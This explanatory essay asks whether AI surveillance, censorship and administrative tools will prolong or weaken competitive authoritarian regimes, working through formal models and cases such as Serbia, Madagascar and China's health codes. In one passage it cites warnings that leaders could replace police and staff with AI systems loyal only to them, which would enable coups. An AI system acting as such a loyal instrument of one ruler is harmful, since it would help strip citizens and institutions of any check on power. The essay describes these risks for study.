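# How advanced AI could change the durability of competitive authoritarian regimes

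## What competitive authoritarian regimes are and what it means for one to last

In a competitive authoritarian regime, the opposition can win elections, but the government uses the state to give itself an advantage. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way named this type of regime in 2002. After the Cold War, dozens of governments in Africa, Latin America, Asia and eastern Europe had adopted multiparty elections without becoming democracies. Scholars tended to describe these countries as moving toward democracy, but Levitsky and Way argued that many were not and needed their own category, in which competition is "real but unfair".

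Competitive authoritarian regimes are still common. Levitsky and Way's *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020) counted 32 in 2019, compared with 35 in the early 1990s. Two thirds of the 2019 group were in Africa, but the list also included Turkey, Bangladesh and Bolivia. In October 2026, their *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* added the United States, though it calls the slide there modest and reversible.

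Competitive authoritarian governments can now buy AI systems that pick out faces in a crowd, delete or write political messages in bulk, and do paperwork that once took many clerks. Scholars disagree about whether such systems will make these regimes last longer or fall sooner. They disagree partly because "last" can mean two different things, and the answer can depend on which is meant.

*Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way 2010), a study of all 35 regimes that were or became competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995, gives the fullest definition. It defines a democracy as having free and fair elections, votes for all adults, broad civil liberties, and no army or clergy standing above the elected government. Levitsky and Way add a fifth condition, a reasonably level playing field between government and opposition. In a competitive authoritarian regime, elections remain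 the main way to gain power, but the government abuses its control of the state badly enough to violate at least one of the conditions on elections, civil liberties and the playing field.

Closed autocracy, which Levitsky and Way call full authoritarianism, lies on the other side of the category. The opposition there has no viable legal route to executive power. Examples include China and Cuba, as well as countries such as Uzbekistan that hold elections whose results are not in doubt. Levitsky and Way treat an election as noncompetitive if the government regularly keeps major candidates out, if repression stops the opposition from campaigning in public, or if fraud is so heavy that the official result has almost nothing to do with how people voted. Some fraud is compatible with real competition. In Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, it came to about a tenth of the vote, which was enough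 to change the outcome but still left people a reason to vote. Officials in a competitive authoritarian regime therefore have reason to worry before an election, unlike those in a closed autocracy.

### How rulers tilt the field

Every government has some advantage over its opponents, so Levitsky and Way set a high threshold for calling the playing field uneven. The government must widely abuse state institutions for its party's benefit, and the abuse must systematically favour the government and seriously handicap the opposition in organizing and competing.

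Television is often the most valuable medium to control, because independent newspapers tend to reach a small urban public. A regime can control stations without owning them. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence service signed contracts with private channels and paid them up to $1.5 million a month to limit coverage of the opposition. Ruling parties can also use money to gain an advantage over their opponents. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, built a business empire worth $4.5 billion and outspent its opponents by more than fifty to one.

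A ruler who fills courts and electoral commissions with loyalists can break the rules these bodies are supposed to enforce and face no penalty. In 1988, Malaysia's packed judiciary settled a split in the ruling party in favour of Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad, and ten years later it let him jail his main rival, Anwar Ibrahim, on dubious charges. A friendly court can also change the electoral rules. Juan Orlando Hernández packed the Supreme Court of Honduras while he led the legislature. After he became president, the court declared that the constitutional ban on second terms did not apply to him, and he won again in a vote marred by irregularities.

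Patronage, the exchange of jobs and benefits for political support, ties ordinary voters to the government. The Serbian Progressive Party had around 750,000 members, more than a tenth of the country's population, and people got jobs through it. *The 2026 Parliamentary Elections in Serbia* (Džihić, 2026) reports that the government also handed out some 400 million euros of public money to about three million people before the December 2023 election. Governments harass opponents whom favours do not win over, often through the law. By 1997, Croatia's independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits. Such suits rarely drive anyone into exile, but they deter all but the boldest from continuing to oppose the government.

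*Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that unequal access to money, media and state institutions often undermines competition more than fraud or repression does. An opposition party without funds or airtime can weaken between elections, and its leaders may accept government posts. By election day, the opposition may be so weak that the government has little need to cheat, and foreign observers find little to condemn.

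### Why rulers hold elections they might lose

Even rulers who could do all this had reason to keep holding elections in the 1990s, because abolishing them put foreign aid at risk. The end of the Cold War took away the foreign sponsors of many dictatorships and left Western governments as the main source of aid. In 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would link aid to democratization and human rights. In sub-Saharan Africa, the number of states that legally allowed only one party fell from 29 in 1989 to none in 1994. But donors looked mainly at whether a country held multiparty elections and much less at whether they were fair, so a tilted election was usually enough to satisfy them.

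That pressure has since weakened, as China and Russia have offered other sources of support and Western governments have lost interest. Cambodia's Hun Sen took advantage of this to ban the main opposition party and jail or exile its leaders. Few others have gone so far, and only five of the original 35 regimes were closed autocracies in 2019. Levitsky and Way think this is partly a matter of legitimacy. Most people around the world value the ability to vote out a bad government, and no other system now has the appeal that communism or military rule had in the 1960s. They also argue that many rulers would like to get rid of the opposition but lack the police, army and party organization to do it, a condition they call "pluralism by default".

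Elections can also give a ruler information. A conference abstract from ECPR (2026), a European association of political scientists, summarises the classic theory that dictators rely on parties, elections and bureaucracies to learn what they would otherwise not know. People who fear the government do not tell it what they think, but a vote count gives some indication of where it is unpopular. If surveillance could supply the same information, rulers would lose one of their reasons for holding elections, though they would still need legitimacy.

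Rulers cannot always control the contests they allow. Opponents can legally challenge the government at the polls, in parliament or in court, and people at home and abroad tend to see these challenges as legitimate. The ruler must then either break the rules openly to stop the challenge, risking isolation and unrest, or let it proceed and risk defeat. Sometimes the ruler's own allies force the decision. In late 2018 the Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko, whose party barely existed as an organization, declared martial law after a Russian naval attack. The declaration would have postponed the coming presidential election, but some of his allies objected and he had to amend it. The vote went ahead on schedule, and he lost heavily.

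### What "lasting" means

An election in a competitive authoritarian regime can leave the ruler in place until another tilted contest a few years later. It can also bring a turnover, in which the ruling leader or party loses power through the vote or immediately after it. A turnover may lead to democratization, after which elections become fair, or the winners may keep the biased courts and broadcasters for their own use. The regime can also end through closure, usually between elections, when the ruler stops allowing elections that the government could lose. Closure ends competitive authoritarianism but leaves the ruler in power.

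| Outcome | Who governs afterwards | Can the government lose the next election? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler survives | The same leader or party | Yes, on a tilted field | Malaysia, 1990–2008 |
| Turnover without democratization | The former opposition | Yes, on a field the new government tilts | Zambia after 1991 |
| Turnover with democratization | The former opposition | Yes, on fair terms | Croatia after 2000 |
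| Closure | The same leader or party | No | Cambodia in the 2010s |

"Durability" can refer to the second or the third column of this table, because a ruling group and a regime type can last for different lengths of time. In Levitsky and Way's 2010 book, a regime counts as "stable" if the ruler or a chosen successor stays for at least three terms. Russia is therefore stable, although by their dates it stopped being competitive authoritarian in 2007, after fifteen years. Zambia is "unstable" because its rulers lost power, although it had become competitive authoritarian in 1990 and was still on their list in 2019.

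The distinction also matters for an old argument about whether such regimes can last. Samuel Huntington wrote in 1991 that a liberalized autocracy was a halfway house that could not stand. Levitsky and Way answered that 19 of their 35 cases had stayed competitive authoritarian for fifteen years or more. This is good evidence that the type survives, but much weaker evidence that any particular ruler is safe, since several of the 19 changed governments during that time.

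Serbia is the newest case. On 25 October 2026 the student protest movement's list won 53.01% of the vote and 140 of the 250 seats in parliament. Aleksandar Vučić, who had dominated the country's politics for more than a decade, conceded defeat, as RFE/RL reported in *Vucic Concedes Electoral Defeat, Setting Stage For New Era Of Serbian Politics*. This is a turnover, but Džihić warns that it is not yet a democratization, because the new government still has to take party politics out of the police and the intelligence services, restore independent courts and break up the old networks of favours.

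Serbia's ruling party lost at the polls, which is the simplest way for a ruler to lose power. Other rulers have tried to steal an election and fallen to the protests that followed. Defection, when officials, soldiers or party insiders refuse orders or change sides, can decide such a crisis or start one. Both have happened in Madagascar. In 2002 President Didier Ratsiraka lost power after a stolen election because the army refused to repress the protesters. Seven years later his successor, Marc Ravalomanana, gave up office when army units mutinied during riots that were not about an election. Cases like these are why Levitsky and Way emphasize organizational power, meaning the size and cohesion of the ruling party, the police and the rest of the state. They found that in countries with few ties to the West, rulers with organizational power mostly stayed in office, while those without it could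 fall to fairly weak opponents.

### Where AI comes in

Rulers can use AI for surveillance, content control and administration. Surveillance means finding out who people are and what they are doing, by recognising faces on camera or searching messages and official records. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of Nikolay Glukhin, an activist whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019.

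Control of content covers censorship, propaganda and the ranking of what people see. Censorship includes filters that remove posts with forbidden words. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) makes propaganda easy to write and to vary. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required large platforms to register any recommendation system that could sway public opinion.

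Administration means using software to make or prepare state decisions and to monitor the state's own staff. During the pandemic, China's Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Similar software could record which police officers leave alerts unanswered, or which local offices report suspiciously little trouble.

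China and Russia are closed autocracies, so these examples are better evidence of the tools' capabilities than of their effect on elections a government might lose.

Face recognition and keyword filters are fairly old, and they have always needed staff. Someone has to look at the alerts a camera network produces, and Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how alerts pile up when officials insist on checking each one, so the system loses the speed that made it attractive. Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to read and write it, ease this constraint. A model can go through every intercepted message, complaint and tax file, follow slang that a keyword filter would miss, and write a summary for each person. An agent, which is a model connected to other software so that it can carry out a task in many steps, can then act on the summary by opening a case, drafting a fine or stopping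 a benefit. A state that collects ten times as much data no longer needs ten times as many readers. It still needs people to make arrests, and Lian points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that they can shirk or disobey.

More capable tools can keep a ruler in power without preserving the competitive authoritarian regime. A ruler who uses them to win tilted elections prolongs both his own rule and the regime. If they make him confident enough to ban the opposition, he stays in power, but the regime becomes a closed autocracy.

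One view is that AI will strengthen these rulers. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, in the *Georgetown Security Studies Review*, argues that AI can isolate and mislead citizens and make surveillance and violence easier to automate. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI will leave these rulers as fragile as before, or more so, because a system that searches for rare opponents must either flag many innocent people or miss real threats. A third view is that the effect depends on the regime and on who uses the tools. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) takes this view and disputes the common assumption that AI favours autocracies.

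## The case that AI will make these regimes last longer

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, made this case in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019), before today's chatbots existed. He called the new tools "a game-changer for authoritarian efforts to shape discourse and crush opposition voices". Two of his examples came from Levitsky and Way's list of 35 regimes. In early 2018 a Malaysian security force announced a deal with the Chinese company Yitu to compare faces from officers' body cameras with a central database. That April CloudWalk, another Chinese company, reportedly agreed to supply face recognition to Zimbabwe's security services and to build a national image database. Malaysia's ruling coalition lost an election in May 2018, too soon after the announcement for the cameras to have mattered.

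In a longer paper from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein listed three advantages AI gives autocrats: it costs much less than older forms of surveillance, it eases the problem of disloyal subordinates, and it works especially well against challengers from outside the regime. Competitive authoritarian rulers face such challengers, including opposition parties and protest movements, at every election.

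### From cheap surveillance to lasting rule

Police need people to listen to tapped telephone calls. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, note that monitoring every landline in a country would cost a government far too much, but that it can search and filter digital messages cheaply. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes the effect of AI as "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor required to sustain surveillance". At least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019, according to an index cited in *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The chapter describes that figure as a likely lower bound.

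Cheaper surveillance matters most to rulers who lack organizational power. Software may give them the reach of a large security service without their having to build one. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) makes this argument about "frail non-democratic governments", which can use AI to track individuals and deter civil disobedience before it starts.

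The ruler must also trust the people who act on the information. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions as AI replaces human work, describes two ways this need restrains governments, both of which automation weakens. Security forces may overthrow a government that treats them or their communities too badly, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Units and individual officers can also refuse particular orders.

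In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a stronger version of the claim. He wrote that "the need to have humans carry out their orders" limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, and that AI would remove the limit. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) also warns that leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. These arguments concern machines that do the work of police and soldiers, a much bigger step than cameras that help police find people.

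Rulers also have to manage powerful insiders. Kaire (2026) argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that dictators often repress the opposition to reassure party officials and officers who fear losing influence. A state-backed AI industry could give a leader new allies who owe him their success, so that he depends less on the old ones. Kaire is referring to China, and thinks nobody yet knows how far this will go. Most competitive authoritarian governments have no comparable industry to use in this way.

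Better information also lets a government target repression more narrowly. A ruler who can tell organizers from ordinary critics might send tax inspectors to a few hundred people and leave millions of voters alone, instead of having to frighten everybody or tolerate the organizers. Amodei imagines an AI that reads billions of conversations to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), a study of China, makes the more modest claim that surveillance lets a government repress some critics and buy off others more precisely and at lower cost.

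This precision is especially useful to a competitive authoritarian ruler because he needs elections that look real, and a tax case against one organizer damages that impression much less than mass arrests would. Dragu and Lupu add that successful prevention leaves few traces. If the police keep a protest from forming, they don't use violence against protesters, and the figures on violent abuse improve.

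The final step is that buying tools of control leads to better tools. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) argue that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other if the technology adds to the ruler's power and his purchases lead to innovation beyond the products he wants. They found both conditions in China. Local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition, the purchases reduced later unrest, and the companies with contracts went on to innovate more for commercial customers as well.

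Few competitive authoritarian regimes could run this loop at home, because they import most of their tools. The World Bank chapter reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import them after unrest. An importer still benefits when Chinese firms improve their products, and it can use the cameras it buys after one protest during the next. But its spending mostly develops foreign industry.

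Some who hold this view also make a longer-run economic argument. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that elites have always needed other people's labour, but that capable AI and humanoid robots could end that dependence, and with it elites' reasons to support public education or democratic institutions. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but very harmful. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* compares an AI economy to an oil state, where the government gets its revenue from an industry that employs few people and can use the money to pay its police and placate the public.

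### A model of prevention and dissent

Dragu and Lupu built a mathematical model of the surveillance part of this argument. The model has two players, a government and an opposition group, and covers how digital technology in general affects an authoritarian government's survival.

The government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression, which means finding and disrupting opponents before they can organize. At the same time, the opposition chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organizing. The government stops the opposition from organizing with probability *S(r)*. If it fails, the opposition brings the government down with probability *G(p)*. The chance that the government falls is therefore [1 − *S(r)*] × *G(p)*. Each side wants to win, but more effort uses more resources.

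Better technology makes work easier for both the regime and its opponents. Mobile phones help activists plan a march, but they also help the police read the activists' messages and locate them.

The result arises because the two sides respond to each other differently. The government represses more when it expects more organizing, but the opposition organizes less when it expects more repression. When technology improves, the government represses more, both because repression is easier and because it expects the opposition to use the new tools. Organizing also becomes easier, but the opposition expects more repression, so its effort may rise or fall. In the model, repression always rises with technology, and so does the chance that the government stops the opposition at the start.

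Dragu and Lupu work through an example in which *S(r)* = *r*, *G(p)* = *p*, and the two sides pay *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*. The government then does best by choosing *r* = *tp*, and the opposition by choosing *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving the two equations together gives the equilibrium, the pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone:

*r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²)

The chance that the government falls is then *t*/(1 + *t*²)². Putting numbers into these formulas shows how it changes:

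| Technology (*t*) | Repression, and chance of stopping the opposition early (*r*) | Opposition effort (*p*) | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

As technology improves, the danger to the government rises at first, peaks where *t* is about 0.58 (the square root of one third), and then falls. Between 0.58 and 1, the opposition still tries harder as technology improves, but prevention grows faster. People who saw social media bring down governments in the Arab Spring and people who now fear surveillance might therefore both be right.

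The early danger disappears if a technology helps only the government. The chance of falling in the example is then 1/(1 + *t*)², which declines from the start. Dragu and Lupu suggest face recognition as one such technology, since opposition groups have little use for it. Their example of a technology that helps only the opposition is WhatsApp, which made organizing easier and may have given governments nothing new. They conclude that rulers who can allow the first kind of technology and block the second are the most likely to entrench themselves.

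The scale of *t* has no units, so nobody can tell where Turkey or Zambia falls on it, or whether any country has passed the peak. The model also treats the government as one actor. Dragu and Lupu recognise that leaders must pay agents and may lose control of them, but they count this as part of the cost of repression, so no officer in the model can change sides. Repression also doesn't create new opponents in the model. In *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, Félix, Duarte and colleagues object to equilibrium models of autocracy more generally, because these models leave out how little the dictator, his allies and his opponents know.

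The model's largest omission for competitive authoritarian regimes is elections. In the model, only an organized group can bring down the government. In reality, voters can turn against a government because prices have risen and vote for an existing legal opposition party. The model therefore supports the claim that better technology will suppress new movements, but gives much less reason to think it will save a ruler who has become unpopular.

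### What the state already knows

AI analysis is of little use without good records. A face recognition system needs named photographs to match against camera images, which is presumably why Zimbabwe's deal included a national database. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, a study of contact tracing in the pandemic, uses the term "legibility" for the knowledge a state needs of its subjects before it can intervene in their lives. Identity, tax, health and benefit files supply much of that knowledge. By this argument, AI should be most useful to rulers whose officials already keep good files.

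Gomes (2026), in *AI-tocracy dynamics*, reaches a similar conclusion with a second formal model, which simulates a regime that invests in digital surveillance to stay in power. Deep autocracy can coexist with fast progress in AI if the government is good at extracting data from what people do. If it is bad at this, deeper authoritarianism comes with declining AI and lower output and welfare.

Poor records complicate the claim that AI will rescue weak governments. The World Bank chapter notes that in many developing countries, data is scattered across agencies and informal systems, often in dozens or hundreds of languages. In sub-Saharan Africa, informal work makes up 85% of employment, so payroll and tax files probably miss most workers. Most competitive authoritarian regimes are in Africa. Weak governments have the most to gain from software that does work they lack the staff for, but they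 also have the sparsest records for it to use.

Regimes with fuller records could do more with AI. *Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan's public sector* describes states that increasingly use AI to filter and evaluate cases, make forecasts and allocate resources. A ruling party that distributes jobs and benefits could use the same systems to track which households received which favours and how their districts then voted.

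### Whether competitive authoritarian regimes gain more than closed ones

One argument is that competitive authoritarian rulers could gain more from AI than rulers who face no real elections, because they are more likely to lose power. An AI tool that shifts a few points of the vote or keeps two opposition parties from cooperating might keep them in office.

These rulers may also have more informative data than rulers of more repressive regimes. A paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", whose abstract the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in 2023, argues that people under heavy repression change their behaviour to protect themselves, so their data contain less information and AI trained on those data performs worse. Preference falsification, the hiding of real political views out of fear, therefore affects the training data too. People in a competitive authoritarian regime still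 join parties, complain online and attend rallies, so a government that watches them may learn more about what they think.

One counterargument is that closed autocracies have far more data than competitive authoritarian regimes and fewer courts to stop them using it. Dragu and Lupu's model supports the point about courts. They suggest treating legal limits as having the opposite effect to technology, because a court that can punish illegal surveillance makes repression harder. They add that China and Russia are already good at controlling which technologies their citizens can use. Amodei also worries most about China and considers other undemocratic countries a lesser risk, mainly because few of them have companies that build the most advanced AI.

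AI tools could improve a ruler's odds of staying in power more in a competitive authoritarian regime than in a closed autocracy, especially if he has already packed the courts. Closed autocracies probably gain more control from these tools, but they have no competitive elections, so that control can't lower their risk of losing one.

Rulers who misjudge public opinion can lose power in votes they expected to win. Dragu and Lupu recall that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military dictator, called a referendum in 1988 because he was confident of winning, and lost it after 15 years in which fear had hidden people's opinions from him. With better information from AI, a ruler might foresee such a defeat and cancel the vote.

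### What has to be true for the view to hold

Rulers of competitive authoritarian regimes have lost power in several ways, and AI would have to block most of them. A government could prevent a defeat like Vučić's in Serbia only by breaking up a movement before it becomes popular, or by persuading enough voters to stay loyal afterwards. AI could save a ruler like Ratsiraka in Madagascar, whose army would not act against protesters, only by keeping the crowd small or suppressing the protests in the soldiers' place. Surveillance of the opposition would not have prevented the mutiny that brought down Ratsiraka's successor.

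A movement that won is weak evidence against this view, though, because movements that a government stifled early are missing from lists of cases. Dragu and Lupu warn that studying only oppositions that organized will underestimate how much technology helps the ruler. A fair test has to measure whether fewer movements form where governments use the tools. It also has to measure changes in the ruler's vote share, since people who are too frightened to organize may still vote against him if they trust the ballot to be secret.

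## The case that AI will leave them as fragile as before, or more so

Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI makes repression cheaper and faster, at least in the short run, but they doubt that a government can use it to find opponents before they act. Software that predicts who will become an opponent will sometimes guess wrong. A ruler can choose whether it more often misses real opponents or flags people who would never have become one, but can't avoid errors altogether. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and expect it to persist however much the technology improves.

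### How the dilemma works

A system of this kind gives each person or message a risk score, and officials choose a cutoff above which the police act. If officials lower the cutoff, the police miss fewer real opponents (false negatives) but punish more innocent people whom the system flags (false positives). Raising the cutoff has the opposite effect.

Both mistakes hurt the ruler politically. People whom the police punish for nothing learn that obedience doesn't protect them, and some become opponents. Opponents whom the system misses can organize while the ruler believes all is calm. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two mistakes, tightening control until public anger forces them to loosen it, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash".

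Whoever sets the cutoff may be punished for only one kind of mistake. Patricia Thornton explains in *Grid Meets Web* that local governments in China could change the rules that decided who got a red health code during the pandemic. Beijing punished local officials who seemed lax about infections, but they had much less to fear from quarantining healthy people. In the weeks before the Communist Party's congress in October 2022, local officials tightened the rules.

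### The arithmetic of rare opponents

The dilemma is worst when opponents are rare, meaning that they make up a small share of the people screened (a low "base rate"). Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is right 99% of the time in a country where one person in 10,000 is a real threat.

In a city of a million people, 100 of them threats, a system that flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else would flag 99 threats and 9,999 innocent people. Only about 1% of the 10,098 people it flagged would be threats.

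A higher cutoff reduces false positives but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the system now flags only one innocent person in a thousand, but finds only 70 of the 100 threats. Of the roughly 1,070 people it flags, 6.5% are threats, and it misses 30 threats.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is true of one test with a fixed error rate, but the police can test the flagged people again. The table assumes that each new test is as accurate as the first and that errors are independent, so a mistake in one test doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely.

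| Tests passed through | Threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Each flag multiplies the odds that a person is a threat by 99, because each test is 99 times as likely to flag a threat as an innocent person. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, are almost even after two flags, and are about 97 to 1 after three.

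But the tests' errors may not be independent. A woman whose brother organizes protests might call him, visit his flat, and mention his arrest in messages. Tests based on calls, locations and messages would then all flag her for the same reason, even if she posed no threat. If a second test repeated all of the first test's mistakes, threats would still make up 1% of the people flagged. If it repeated half of them, the share would rise only to about 2%. And a careful organizer who leaves his phone at home might pass all the tests.

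Better AI therefore helps most when it adds a new kind of evidence. If the police use a language model to analyze the woman's messages, they might learn that she only asks her brother to dinner, which a count of phone calls can't show. But the police can't easily check how often such a system is wrong, because they rarely learn about the opponents they missed.

The effect also depends on what the police do with a flag. Arresting everyone the system flags makes nearly 10,000 enemies in the city, but if the police only look more closely, most of the innocent people never find out they were flagged. Language models can now do the first reading, so these checks slow the system down less than they used to.

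### Opponents who are already known

A person flagged by a test is much more likely to be a real threat if the police start from a list of suspects. Suppose one in 20 people on the list is a threat. Among 1,000 suspects, a single test that is right 99% of the time flags about 50 threats and about ten innocent people, so about 84% of those it flags are threats.

Anastasopoulos and Lian concede this point. They write that AI works well for identifying known people in controlled settings, filtering content with predictable cues and sorting leads for human review. Their objection applies to searches of millions of people whom the state has no prior reason to suspect. In 2019, police in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou already had software that let them track chosen people without such a search. Officers could make a list of people, get hourly updates on them and set an alarm for when one approached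 a particular place, according to The New York Times' *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019).

This concession covers much of what a competitive authoritarian ruler wants to do. Opposition leaders in these regimes register parties, stand for parliament and give speeches, so the government knows who they are, where they work and often who pays for their campaigns. It can order tax inspections of them without predicting anything.

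The dilemma remains where opponents are both rare and hidden, such as an official who secretly passes documents to journalists, an officer who plans to disobey, or a student who will lead next year's protests but has not yet joined one. A ruler who holds elections has as much trouble finding such people as a dictator who does not.

Ordinary voters who dislike the government are common. If 45% of adults plan to vote against the ruler, a test that is right only 80% of the time gives a list on which about 77% of the people are opposition voters. A government can't arrest that many people, but it could use the list to decide which districts get a new road before the vote.

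False positives may harm a regime more where people can vote. In Selcuk Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos imagines a system that finds 100 real threats but also flags 100,000 other people, some of whom then turn against the regime. A 1% error rate would produce that many false positives in a country of ten million. If six million people vote and all 100,000 switch from the government to the opposition, the gap between the two sides would move by more than three percentage points, enough to decide a close election. The real effect would be smaller, since some of the 100,000 would have voted for the opposition anyway and others would be too frightened to vote.

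### Adaptation, false reports and exaggerated fear

Even an accurate system can get worse with use. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. If the police search for certain words, people invent new ones, leave their phones at home or, as activists in Moscow did, paint their faces to confuse cameras. Because the software learned from past behaviour, the police must keep retraining it.

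Evading surveillance helps a secret network more than it helps a political party. A small group of activists can stop using their phones, but a party that hides its meetings from the police also hides them from voters. Adaptation therefore has drawbacks for the opposition too, and they can be serious during an election campaign.

Officials distort the data as well. Local officials have reason to report fewer incidents when the leadership wants calm and to exaggerate the danger when it wants vigilance. Companies can overstate the accuracy of the surveillance systems they sell. A leader may then trust a risk score because it looks precise, although it rests on the same doubtful reports that officials have always sent.

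Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. If past records lead a government to send more police to one district, the police will find more trouble there, and the new records will seem to confirm the old ones. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) argues that such loops will be much worse in autocracies, where few people can criticize them openly. Competitive authoritarian regimes fall somewhere between democracies and full autocracies. Their newspapers and opposition deputies can expose some failures, and elections give the ruler a vote count that his subordinates can't entirely invent.

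Lastly, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI surveillance can work as a bluff. People who think AI sees everything may censor themselves far beyond what the police could actually monitor, much as prisoners in the panopticon, a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, would behave because they never knew when the guard was looking. Once people see the system fail, they argue, this fear can turn quickly into anger.

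To support this, they cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But rejecting a computer's advice is different from no longer fearing the police. Someone who learns that cameras often identify the wrong person might become more afraid, since staying out of politics would no longer keep him safe. A few well-publicized arrests could also sustain the bluff for years, even if it isn't true for everyone.

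### Opinions that people hide

Fear keeps people from saying what they think, which also keeps their ruler from knowing. The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term "preference falsification", used the idea in *Now out of Never* (1991) to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who made them. Citizens who despised their governments pretended to support them, so each citizen saw a country full of apparent supporters.

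A small example shows how such a country can change suddenly. Imagine ten people who all dislike the government. One will protest alone. The second and third will each join only if they see two others protesting, the fourth needs three, the fifth four, and so on. One person protests, nobody joins, and the country looks loyal. But if a price rise makes the second person a little angrier, so that he will join a single protester, the third person sees two people protesting and joins them. The fourth then joins, and soon all ten are protesting.

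Software trained on how these people behaved the day before would have rated nine of them loyal. Only one person's feelings had changed, and he had told nobody. Surveillance can make this problem worse because people hide more when they know the state is listening. This is the difficulty behind the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

In a competitive authoritarian regime, people who oppose the government don't have to wait for others to oppose it openly first. They can pretend to support it until election day and then vote as they like, provided they trust the ballot to be secret. Nicaragua's election of February 1990 may be an example. Envío's *After the Poll Wars* (1990) lists five polls from the last weeks of the campaign that gave the ruling Sandinistas leads of 16 to 36 points. The opposition coalition won, 55% to 41%. Howard Schuman, a survey researcher at the University of Michigan, suggested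 that Nicaraguans had trusted the secrecy of the ballot but not the pollsters.

Others explained the result differently. One polling firm thought its figures had been right and voters had changed their minds in the last week, after President Daniel Ortega failed to announce an end to the military draft at his final rally. Envío doubted that repression was the cause and put more weight on social pressure and an old habit of telling the authorities what they want to hear. Unless voters did change their minds late, the ruling party planned its campaign around false numbers.

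Better analysis might have warned the government. Cirilo Otero, whose firm Itztani did the fieldwork for two of the polls, said afterwards that people's answers about the draft and the economy had pointed toward the opposition, but that his firm had paid too much attention to the question about voting. People who hide how they will vote may still complain about prices. An AI system that combines many such harmless remarks could detect some of this hidden opposition, which is probably the best reply to the claim that AI can't tell a ruler what people think.

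### China's health codes and the protests of 2022

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's Health Code apps, which combined what users reported about their health with location data from phones, public transport and building entrances. Thornton says local governments added their own information, such as where infections clustered. The screening was sensitive enough to give some healthy people red codes, often with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. These errors fit the calibration dilemma well.

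The best-known scandal fits it less well. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped allowing withdrawals, and depositors began to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. In June, the health codes of 1,317 depositors turned red, 446 of them after the depositors had reached the city. Local staff at first blamed database errors, according to media reports cited by Global Times, a state newspaper. But an official inquiry found that two officials had decided to give depositors red codes and had ordered three others to do it, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

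The system made no mistake about who these people were. Officials used it against people they had already identified, a use that Anastasopoulos and Lian concede works. The episode supports their argument in another way, because it damaged trust in the codes. Even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that such misuse could undermine the legitimacy of the campaign against Covid.

The red codes also failed to end the protests. Several thousand depositors later gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them. Software could keep some people at home, but the government still needed men willing to use force. Lian stresses this dependence.

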